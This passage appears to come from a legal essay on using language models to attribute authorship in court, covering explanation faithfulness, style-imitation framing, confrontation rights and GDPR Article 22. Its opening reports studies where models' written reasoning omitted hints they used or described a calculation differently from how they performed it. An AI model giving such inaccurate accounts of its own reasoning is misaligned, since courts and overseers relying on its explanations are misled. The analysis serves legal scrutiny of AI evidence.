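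Research on other tasks has also found that a model's explanation can omit or misstate how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues slipped hints into test questions. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

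These were older models. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol became more accurate when it had to list its observations before giving a verdict, which suggests that writing them down affected the verdict. But models often disagreed with each other about which observation mattered most, even when they reached the same verdict and cited much of the same evidence.

A lawyer can use a model's explanation as a list of things to test. Suppose a model names a dispatcher as the writer of an email, and the explanation cites his habit of writing "alot". An expert can correct the spelling and run the email through the model again several times. If the model keeps naming him, the misspelling probably didn't produce the result, and the court should not let the prosecutor present it to the jury as the model's reason.

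### "Somebody imitated me"

The dispatcher might accept that the email sounds like him but argue that a colleague used AI to copy his style. Desai and colleagues show that this is possible. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in the style of each, without giving it any writing samples. They then asked the same model who had written the comments.

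| Accounts | Number | Model attributed at least one imitation to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

So the people a model can identify most reliably are also the easiest to frame. This weakens the evidence against the dispatcher if an imitator is a realistic possibility. Since each account had two imitations, the 45 percent figure means that between 22 and 45 percent of the individual imitations in that group succeeded. If the model names such a person for 90 percent of the texts he wrote, the likelihood ratio for "he wrote it" against "someone used this model to imitate him" is only about 2 to 4, however large it might be against an ordinary stranger.

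In the experiment, the same model wrote and judged the comments, which may have made the imitations easier to recognize. Nobody tested whether they would fool a human reader or another method. An earlier model's imitations did not get past the authorship verification methods researchers tried. A detector might also flag the email as AI-generated, which would support the dispatcher's account. But a short threat gives a detector little text to analyze, and a colleague could have imitated him without AI.

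The dispatcher would need some evidence that it happened in this case. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a similar approach for deepfakes, though it does not think a rule is needed yet. A party who claims that AI fabricated an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The dispatcher could start by pointing to a colleague who had a grudge and access to the account that sent the email. But he might never learn of such a person if the police stopped looking once the model had named him.

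### Confronting a machine

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a laboratory analyst tested suspected drugs and then left her job. A different analyst, who had not done the tests, used her notes to tell the jury what the substances were. The Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his own opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them to prove what the analyst stated. The defendant may then have a right to question the analyst, but only if the statements were "testimonial", meaning roughly that the analyst made them for use in a prosecution. The Court left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

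Lower courts disagree about how far the decision goes. According to the committee, most have read it to bar an expert from relying on an absent analyst's testimonial report, even if the jury never sees it.

Suppose an expert tells the jury that Fable 5.2 attributed the email to the dispatcher. As in *Smith*, the expert is passing on a conclusion that came from another source, but several federal appeals courts have held that a machine's output is not the statement of a witness. The dispatcher could therefore have a stronger right to question a junior analyst about handwritten notes than to challenge the model's answer, even if the answer is the more important evidence.

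Courts could treat the developer as the witness. A New York appeals court did so with TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2019), as the opinion in *Pickett* notes. The court considered the program's report testimonial but found no violation of the defendant's right to confront witnesses, because Perlin, the program's creator, was available for cross-examination. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2022. Perlin could explain what he had designed TrueAllele to do with a DNA sample, but no engineer at Anthropic could explain in the same way why Fable 5.2 chose the dispatcher.

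Cross-examination exposes mistakes by letting a lawyer vary the questions and see whether the answers hold up. Retesting a model does this better than questioning its developer. A right to confront a machine would therefore be most useful if it let the defence run the model before the trial, on texts the defence chooses.

### Article 22 and decisions by machines in Europe

Outside the criminal courts, people in the European Union have some protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person may still give their own view, contest the decision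 and demand that a human intervene.

If the depot were in Germany and its software automatically suspended whichever employee a model named, the dispatcher could invoke Article 22. If a manager read the model's answer and then suspended him, the company would argue that a human had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The dispatcher could argue that a manager who simply accepted the model's answer had drawn strongly on it.

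The regulation also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. *Pickett* took a similar approach in a murder case, and here it applies to decisions such as refusing a loan.

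If the company used a language model, it would have trouble giving such an explanation truthfully. The human review may achieve little unless the reviewer also considers independent evidence, such as login records for the account that sent the email.

Article 22 does not cover police investigations. A 2016 EU directive forbids police from making solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone, unless a law permits them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. If a detective gets a name from a chatbot and then decides to make an arrest, the decision is not solely automated, so the dispatcher would have to rely on that country's ordinary rules on arrest and disclosure.
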